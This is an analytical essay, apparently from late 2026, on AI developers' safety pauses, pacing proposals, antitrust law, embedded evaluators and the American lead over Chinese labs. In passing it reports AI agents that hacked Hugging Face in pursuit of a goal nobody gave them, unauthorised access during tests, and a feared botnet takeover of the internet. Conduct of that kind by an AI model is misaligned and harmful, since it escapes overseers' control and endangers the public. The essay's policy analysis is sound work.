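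The fall in Alphabet's shares is a poor estimate of what a safety pause would cost. Investors had learned that Google's model was weaker than they expected, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic delayed models that they considered unusually capable. Customers may wait a month for an unusually capable model, but they have less reason to wait for one that is still catching up.

| Slowdown in 2026 | Trigger | Length | Known cost | What competitors did | Position afterwards |
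|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, some training | Hugging Face breach; Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks; over a month at most for the largest run | About 20% of monitored inference compute; research delays | Anthropic released Fable 5.1, but had paused some training too | Astra led most of OpenAI's published comparisons |
| Anthropic, Mythos release | The model's hacking ability | Nine weeks until Fable 5 | Sales to the public; up to $100 million in credits | OpenAI also restricted models with strong hacking abilities | Fable 5 led Anthropic's benchmarks |
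| Anthropic, changes to training environments | Flawed environments | About a month | Staff time; delayed product features | No known response | Released Fable 5 in June |
| Anthropic, higher-risk training | Unauthorised access during tests | Several weeks | No figure published | OpenAI was also holding back training | Released Fable 5.1; Astra overtook it on most of OpenAI's comparisons |
| Google, Gemini 3.5 Pro | Weak coding | Months | Alphabet shares fell nearly 3% | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 | Lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic |

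### When developers moved faster or promised less

In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised to publish. According to Fortune (2025), Google had made that promise in several agreements, including the one it signed in Seoul. Google replied that it had tested the model before release, but that doesn't explain why the public had to wait for the results. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

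OpenAI adapted its testing to a faster schedule in April 2025. Its new *Preparedness Framework* said the company could now release better models more often, so it needed evaluations that could keep up. OpenAI therefore relied mainly on automated tests and reserved slower, in-depth evaluations for periodic checks and cases of doubt. Automated tests may be enough for a small update, but relying on them leaves less time to discover what a substantially new model can do.

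In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, a change highlighted in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). It argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that much of the problem needed society-wide solutions. The press report *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) attributed another change, the competitor clause, to growing pressure on developers to release models quickly.

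In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and blamed competition more openly. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In June, The Irish Times (2026) reported that the company was still warning about unilateral pauses.

Anthropic withheld Mythos in April and paused some of its training in the summer, though its competitors had not agreed to do the same. It was evidently able to show more restraint than it was willing to promise. The company could reply that it can accept voluntary restraint because it is free to stop as soon as the disadvantages become too great, but that freedom also means outsiders can't rely on the restraint as they could on a promise.

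### Why a longer pause could turn out differently

The slowdowns by OpenAI and Anthropic lasted weeks, and a developer loses much more in a longer slowdown. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a developer that stops completely for a month ends up with about 17 per cent less than it would otherwise have had, and one that stops for nine months ends up with about 81 per cent less. OpenAI did not stop completely even for two weeks. According to its usage figures, other models used most of the computing power that Astra stopped using in early August.

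Both companies were also near the front. OpenAI's releases had fallen behind the pace of its rivals', according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but the company had a very strong model almost ready. A smaller developer with no such model and less money might lose customers or investors during an equally long pause. The evidence comes from just two companies over about five months, so it can't show how often that would happen.

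Their motives are also hard to judge. Altman said that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum". But both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and another breach could have damaged those plans. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) argued that calls for a coordinated slowdown let both companies look like champions of safety without having to do much. The pauses did delay research and take staff from other work, but a company that fixes a problem likely to embarrass it again may not be sacrificing much. A harder test would be a danger that threatened the public but was unlikely to be traced to the developer.

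Most of what outsiders know about the length and extent of the pauses comes from the companies. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, independently investigated how OpenAI's models behaved in the July breach, but they did not review how much training had stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. OpenAI announced the restart of its largest run four days after it happened. It said new safety and security requirements were in place, but it had not published in advance what results would allow the run to resume.

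## Attempts to slow down together

A developer that slows down alone has to guess how long its competitors will hold back too. In the summer of 2026, staff across the industry began asking for a way to slow down together, and by September the heads of the largest developers had publicly backed the idea. They called it pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development without stopping it. The proposals all treated competitors' speed as changeable, but they differed greatly on who should change it.

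### The July statement

On July 28, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version listed 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, and John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines. A week later it had more than 1,300, according to Gottheimer (2026), a US congressman who supported the signatories.

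The signatories argued that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They said society might need more time, but every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

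The signatories were therefore asking only for the ability to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as something to use if slowing down ever became necessary. The signatories did not promise to do anything differently in the meantime, and most could not have made such a promise for their employers.

However, the statement was closer to company policy than most staff petitions are. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

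In a comment beside his signature, Schulman went further than the statement, saying he would like developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. In a September 4 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the signers similarly called on all frontier developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and let third parties verify it, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

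### Amodei's plan

Eight days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a large group of AI agents pursued a goal that nobody had given them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over much of the internet.

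Amodei also said that developers should use the extra time to study dangerous behaviour in their models. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now observe the dangerous behaviour directly, and he thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

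Under his definition, pacing means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. It does not mean halting training, and he expects progress to "still seem fast".

| Part of the plan | What would happen | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's check safety practices, report incidents and help assess how models are trained | Nothing at Anthropic, which committed to it at once |
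| Coordination among democracies | Frontier companies set common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Other companies, and government support where the law is an obstacle |
| Global coordination | The US and other democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones | Governments, and some way to verify compliance |

The only part that Anthropic adopted alone, embedded evaluators, does not slow anything down, since a company can train models at full speed while evaluators watch. Amodei starts there because, he argues, no company will trust a promise to go slower unless somebody can check it. In the stag hunt described earlier, embedded evaluators would make competitors more likely to recognise a careful developer as careful. If companies later agreed to slow down, the evaluators would make that agreement easier to keep.

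### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four largest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis joined Amodei in supporting the principle that safety should come before growth, even at a cost.

The endorsement of a slower pace by Altman, Musk and Hassabis was a real change for companies that had spent years feuding, and in a stag hunt it could make each of them more willing to be careful. But it did not commit the three men to a specific rate of progress, a starting date or a model that their companies would hold back. If a company doubles the size of its training runs every five months instead of every four, as it had planned, it has slowed down, but its training runs still grow more than fivefold in a year.

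The endorsements were also compatible with supporting a pause only if others paused too. Hassabis had said in January that he would probably favour a pause if every competitor paused, and he could support Amodei's essay without going further. The day after Berkowitz's article, Cheng (2026) observed in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing the industry to speed up. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers' reactions were mixed.

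### Why an agreement to slow down can be illegal

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The usual example is companies agreeing to produce less so that prices rise. An agreement to improve products more slowly can also harm customers. If two companies each charge $20 a month for a chatbot and agree to delay their next models by six months, each subscriber pays $120 over that period for an older model than competition would have provided.

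Courts treat a bare agreement to limit output as illegal, whatever the companies' reasons. They weigh harms and benefits more fully when an agreement is part of a useful joint activity, such as setting technical standards. Developers would argue that a pacing agreement is part of such an activity, but they could not count on winning.

The closest precedent seems to be *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), and it is discouraging. An engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price when bidding for work, arguing that low bids would lead to careless engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law does not let competitors justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who say that a race is making them careless would be making much the same argument.

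The law still leaves companies considerable freedom. A company may slow down on its own, even in response to a competitor slowing down, as long as the two have not agreed to do so. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would restrict them all, so asking Washington for help with pacing, as the July signatories did, is fairly safe.

Offers between competitors are riskier. If a developer publicly offers to slow down when its competitors do, a court could read the announcement as an invitation to collude. If the competitors accept, the announcement becomes evidence of an agreement. A company's lawyers therefore have particular reason to discourage the statements most likely to end a race.

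### The waiver and the subscribers' lawsuit

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Altman replied that safety work does not need to wait for one.

A good legal argument supports Altman's view. A developer can hire evaluators, strengthen its monitoring, publish its test methods or delay its own model without anyone's permission. It needs legal protection mainly when it wants to agree with competitors on how fast they will all develop AI. Altman's point therefore applies to most of what a company would do to make its own models safer, but it does not remove the legal obstacle to a shared limit.

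A waiver might not remove that obstacle either. If it covered only talks, companies could compare their safety problems but would still take a legal risk by agreeing on a pace of development. Full protection would have to come from Congress, because the Justice Department can promise not to sue but can't stop customers from suing, and customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses.

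On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown.

To succeed, the subscribers must show an agreement, not just similar behaviour. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. Four endorsements in nine hours look more coordinated than four spread over a year, but an innocent explanation is that the other executives were responding to a public essay. The subscribers would also have to show that they received worse models or paid more as a result.

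The case is awkward for the companies. Their simplest defence is that they agreed on nothing and that their models have kept improving as before, but critics of the September announcements make the same claims about them.

### Exemption, guidance or rules

In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of antitrust experts' answers to a question about AI. Most of the experts opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

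One reason to oppose an antitrust exemption is that talks about pace can easily turn into talks about business. To agree on when each company may train its next model, executives would have to discuss release dates, computing power and perhaps customers, the information they would need to divide up a market. The largest companies could also choose a pace that suited them and hindered a newcomer. An exemption would be hard to withdraw once companies had organised themselves around it. In 2007, a commission Congress had created to review the antitrust laws recommended granting exemptions only rarely.

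Antitrust guidance would be a smaller step. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. The agencies could issue a similar statement about AI, telling developers that they may exchange incident reports, test methods and descriptions of safeguards but must not discuss prices or release dates. That would probably be enough for most safety cooperation, but it would do little to reassure companies that wanted to cap their training runs, and private customers could still sue.

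A government could also set the pace by law. It could forbid every developer to train beyond some point until evaluators approve that developer's safeguards. The companies wouldn't need to agree with one another, and the law would also bind developers that would never have joined a voluntary agreement.

Amodei moved towards this option during the autumn. In September, he described companies coordinating with government support. On November 30, he summarised the same step as governments and industry working together to govern the pace, and he outlined a law to do this. The law would require companies to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also control the pace of frontier development as a whole and set speed limits to keep recursive self-improvement from running its full course. The antitrust problem may explain part of this shift, though a law would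 also solve the problem of unwilling competitors.

The disadvantage is that it depends on Congress and the president. On September 29, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence prompted those remarks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page pact that day, and President Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. The pact refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

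The Accord extended part of Amodei's plan to companies that had not accepted it before, including Meta, which was not among the four that endorsed a slower pace on September 12. But evaluators and boards can oversee a company without slowing it down, and Basu described the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start." David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, treated it as sufficient and said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

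A moral obligation has some force when the signatories care about their reputation with the president and the public. But it assures competitors much less than a contract or a law, because no one has defined what counts as a breach or what happens after one. A developer deciding whether to slow down would therefore learn little from its competitors' signatures about how fast they will move.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

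Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators has progressed furthest. On September 18, it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

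On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access comparable to an employee's. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and had begun talking to Hugging Face.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements. Evaluators should not own shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture fits this description poorly. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government money would be better,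 but says neither exists yet.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

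METR's published work is some evidence against the charge of bias. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR considered it plausible that the company's July models had crossed a threshold that Anthropic said they had not. METR would have been unlikely to publish that if it only wanted to please Anthropic.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but the evaluators have less authority. A bank cannot remove its supervisor, who can call on a regulator with legal power to restrict the bank. METR can publish a warning, but it cannot stop a training run, and Anthropic could end its access. The evaluators can therefore make it embarrassing for Anthropic to break a promise, but only if the promise is clear enough for people to tell when it has been broken.

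Outsiders can also learn less when a developer controls the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the deletions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

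To check whether Anthropic had slowed down, a competitor would want to know how much computing power it used, how well its unreleased models performed and which methods had worked. Anthropic can reasonably keep this information private, because it would help the competitor catch up, but doing so makes a joint slowdown hard to verify. One solution is for the same evaluators to work inside several companies and publish only whether each has kept to an agreed limit. Every company would then have to trust the evaluators' judgment, so their independence would matter even more than it does now.

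The judgment is still very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on its assessment, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

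If the developers had agreed to go no faster than 1.5 times their earlier pace, the same data could show that Anthropic had kept the agreement or had gone almost twice as fast as the limit allowed. A limit on inputs, such as the computing power in a single training run, would be much easier to check but would miss progress from better algorithms. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about both the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence.

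### Which pledges bind

By early December, few of the year's pledges required a company to do anything that did not depend on someone else.

| Pledge or proposal | Whom it waits for | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | No one | METR's team in place since October; no common standards for access or reporting |
| Outside evaluators at all six Accord companies | No one, but only "morally binding" | Signed September 29; OpenAI and Anthropic were already expanding such work |
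| Common safety standards and a limit on pace | Other companies or Congress | Amodei published an outline for legislation on November 30 |
| Antitrust waiver for safety talks | US government | Most experts in the Chamber's November survey opposed a formal exemption |
| International tools for pacing | US and other governments | The US has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |

Even the pledge on evaluators binds Anthropic only to a limited extent, because the company made it unilaterally and can withdraw it the same way, as it did its promise to pause. But outsiders would notice if METR's team left, while they might not notice if a company privately decided that its competitors were too careless for a conditional promise to apply.

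Amodei also wrote in November that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following his proposed legislation voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. Until it does, the company is free to stop.

### Could the companies slow down now?

Sceptics say that executives who want a slower pace could just slow down, and they got some evidence for this view that autumn. On November 5, less than two months after Amodei's essay, Scripps News ran an Associated Press story, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), based on METR's finding that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Four days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. The research group Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the model had scored a record 174 on its index of AI capabilities, ahead of the earlier trend.

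Neither fact proves that Anthropic ignored its own advice. METR began its assessment in August, before the essay, and mostly measured a speed-up that had already happened and that Amodei cited as a reason to slow down. Anthropic had probably also done much of the work on Fable 5.2 by September. Still, eight weeks of public support for pacing had not produced a visible slowdown.

METR's assessment supports the sceptics more strongly in another respect. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, a simple calculation suggests it would fall to about 1.2 times the old pace without that help. Anthropic decides how much of its research to hand to AI, so it can slow down directly, without a waiver or an agreement. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, so the pace is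 unlikely to fall unless somebody chooses to lower it.

Amodei replies that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that slows down alone risks losing that advantage. Suppose, for example, that a leader and its competitor both advance at twice the old pace, and the competitor would need three months to reach the leader's present position. If only the leader returns to the old pace, the competitor catches up after six months. A company that slows down without a lead falls behind at once.

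The leading companies were close to that second case in November. Fable 5.2 scored five points above the previous record on Epoch's index, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the index's earlier rate of about 14 points a year, that was a little over four months of progress. Eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer model had roughly tied it. Anthropic could hardly have relied on its lead during a long slowdown.

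Each company can slow down now, as the sceptics say, but the companies are right that they could lose their position in a long slowdown. The summer's pauses suggest that they can stop for a few weeks without losing it. Competition doesn't easily explain why their promises lack detail. A developer could announce today the limit it would accept, the measurements it would let evaluators publish and the number of competitors that would have to join. It would not fall behind before the others accepted, and they would know exactly what they had to match. The main obstacle is antitrust law, which is a good reason to seek guidance quickly. But a developer could avoid most of the legal risk by putting the same numbers in a proposal to Congress.

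## The lead over Chinese developers

An American law could set a pace for every developer in the United States, but it couldn't bind DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. Anyone who wants American companies to slow down therefore has to make an assumption about Chinese ones, and most US developers take the Chinese companies' speed as given. Amodei does so in his September essay, where he argues that a slowdown among democracies must be "limited by the lead" that their companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Shultz (2026) quotes Amodei's reasons in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If democracies slow by more than their lead, Amodei expects the Chinese projects to pull ahead, run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and perhaps gain the means to dominate democracies militarily.

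### How much time a lead buys

Suppose American developers have a nine-month lead and both sides advance at the same speed. If the Americans drop to half speed, they make nine months' worth of progress over the next 18 months. The Chinese make 18 months' worth and draw level. With speeds measured against today's,

time until the follower catches up = lead / (follower's speed − leader's speed).

The "delay gained" below is the extra time the leader takes to reach the level at which others catch up with it, compared with going at full speed.

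| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Follower catches up after | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 months | 9 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 18 months | 9 months |
| 0.8 | 1 | 45 months | 9 months |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 30 months | 15 months |

As long as the follower keeps its normal speed, the leader gains nine months no matter how it spreads the slowdown. In that case, Amodei is right that the lead sets the limit. The limit is tighter if the follower speeds up and looser if it slows down too.

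Even nine months is less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, so by his own reasoning the democracies need a longer lead, slower AI progress in China or an agreement. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says he believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any estimate of the American lead, and that international coordination is therefore probably necessary.

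The calculation also assumes that both sides are moving at the same speed now. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. If Chinese developers haven't matched that increase, Anthropic could halve its speed and its lead would stop growing but not shrink. If Chinese developers automate their own research next year, they will catch up sooner than the table shows.

The argument applies only to a joint slowdown, because if one American company slowed down alone, another American company would overtake it long before a Chinese one did.

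It is also unclear what being overtaken would mean. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what the lead is in. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots and factories, and a higher benchmark score doesn't give a country the capacity to build drones. Being a few months behind on a general index need not lead to military defeat. Amodei's fear is more plausible if AI soon does most AI research, because a small lead could then grow quickly.

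### Estimates of the gap

Published estimates of the gap in 2026 differ mainly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Time behind on its capabilities index | Average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) | Scores from several sets of tests | March 2026 | 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on method |
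| Stanford's AI Index, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) | Performance of the best models | Published April 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) | Model performance | June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) | Performance of the top models | October 2026 | About 3% |
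| Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* | Time behind competitors | November 2026 | Possibly up to 9 months |

The percentages are of little use for pacing. If an American model scores 97 on an easy test and a Chinese model scores 94, the gap is about 3 per cent. On a harder test, the same two models might score 40 and 20. Neither result shows how many months the Chinese developer needs to catch up.

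*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that analysts who estimate the lead in months usually measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. Amodei's argument depends instead on how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, and any estimate of that is a forecast.

The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps can differ considerably. A commenter in the forum thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) noted that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, scored 162 on Epoch's index. An American model had first beaten that score on April 23, so Moonshot was six months behind by the backward-looking measure. But Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, and at the index's earlier rate of about 14 points a year, Moonshot would need about ten months to gain the 12 points needed to match it. The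 forward-looking gap is longer because the American frontier had sped up.

Both figures describe released models, so they can understate the capabilities that developers in either country have. Anthropic's public models, for example, understated its capabilities while it was withholding Mythos Preview. Self-reported scores are another source of error. SPAR found that developers overstated their results by about five percentage points on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

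A lead of six to ten months is a reasonable estimate for late 2026, and the gap seems to have widened since the spring. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, the strongest of which are Chinese, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. A nine-month lead is a fair assumption for the calculation, though towards the high end of the range.

### When the follower learns from the leader

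Amodei's limit treats Chinese progress as independent of American progress. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that people should instead ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. It separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips, stolen secrets and distillation.

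In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities through research. Suppose that 60 per cent of Chinese progress is homegrown and the other 40 per cent rises and falls with the speed of the American frontier. If the Americans halve their speed, Chinese speed drops to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. This is the last row of the first table, in which the leader gains 15 months. Under these assumptions,

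delay gained = lead / homegrown share of the follower's progress.

If only half of Chinese progress were homegrown, a nine-month lead would buy 18 months.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for that share, but there is good evidence that distillation happens on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

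Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere do use it, and it isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models this way. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap was narrowing, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

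Anthropic's claims about distillation weaken the argument that the lead over China limits how much American developers can slow down. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company said in July that Chinese competitors were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. The more accurate this claim is, the more a slowdown in America would also slow China. Anthropic can't easily claim both that Chinese companies owe their progress to American models and that they would carry on at full speed without better ones to copy.

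However, the effect would take time. Chinese developers could keep learning from models already on the market, and they would have to rely more on their own research as they caught up. An American company that slowed its research but released its models sooner might even help them for a while.

Blocking distillation would work faster. If it removed the full 40 per cent of Chinese speed in the example, that speed would fall to 0.6, and an American frontier moving at half speed would stay ahead for 90 months. That estimate is far too optimistic, because Chinese developers would find substitutes, but it shows why Amodei wants a crackdown alongside pacing.

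A nine-month lead would disappear overnight if someone stole the leading model's weights. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) calls a lead that others can steal or copy "functionally illusory" and argues that a slower pace would give American companies time to improve their security.

### Chip export controls

Amodei takes the Chinese government's intentions largely as given, but he treats the lead as something the United States can lengthen. Export controls are the main tool. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted the sale of the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. With fewer chips, Chinese developers can train fewer large models, run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers.

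Among the leading developers, Anthropic is the strongest supporter of maintaining a lead over Chinese developers. It has described two versions of 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which China is competitive near the frontier. It thinks tighter controls on computing power and action against distillation would help bring about the first. In June, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for democracies to share supply chains while denying them to adversaries. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described this as Cold War logic.

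OpenAI and Google have been more selective about export controls. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI wanted to keep controls on China but give more countries easy access to American AI. Google's submission that month warned that some export rules placed a disproportionate burden on American cloud companies. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips covered by the controls, has resisted them most openly. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025. That December, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Anthropic's and Nvidia's positions both suit their businesses, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them.

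The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. But only part of this gap is due to the controls. American companies would have bought more chips anyway, because private investment in AI was 23 times as high in the United States, according to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web.

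The advantage in chips has not produced a steadily growing lead in models either. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If computing power were the only factor, Chinese developers should have fallen further behind every year. Their gap has averaged seven months since 2023, so something has been offsetting their disadvantage. Possible explanations include distillation and the leaner, more efficient approach that Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts see in Chinese companies.

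Parrack finds these figures encouraging for pacing, because an American developer could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with under a third of its own computing power and spend the rest on safety, security and serving customers. Even if Chinese models became as capable as American ones, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. This depends on keeping the chip advantage, so export controls seem to support pacing. But they also make an agreement harder to reach, because they give Chinese officials reason to suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back.

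### What Chinese developers and officials have promised

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, promised to publish a safety framework when it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but it still had not done so in July 2026. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed domestic commitments to test their models for dangers, protect the models and be more open about them. These commitments were much less specific than a framework with capability thresholds. The most detailed Chinese framework of that kind is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets "red lines" that models should not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning.

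Chinese companies face more government control before release than American ones. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials have used these requirements mainly to control political content and protect data. This shows that Beijing can delay a model's release, but it is weak evidence that it would do so over the risk of losing control of a model. A governance framework that Chinese standards officials revised in September 2025 does discuss that risk, but it is guidance and carries no penalties.

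China's talks with the United States have produced small results. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. By the time Xi visited Washington in September 2026, worries about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

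Bureaucracy may slow further progress. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that, in both governments, the people who know how to evaluate models are often not the ones with authority.

### Has anyone tested China's refusal?

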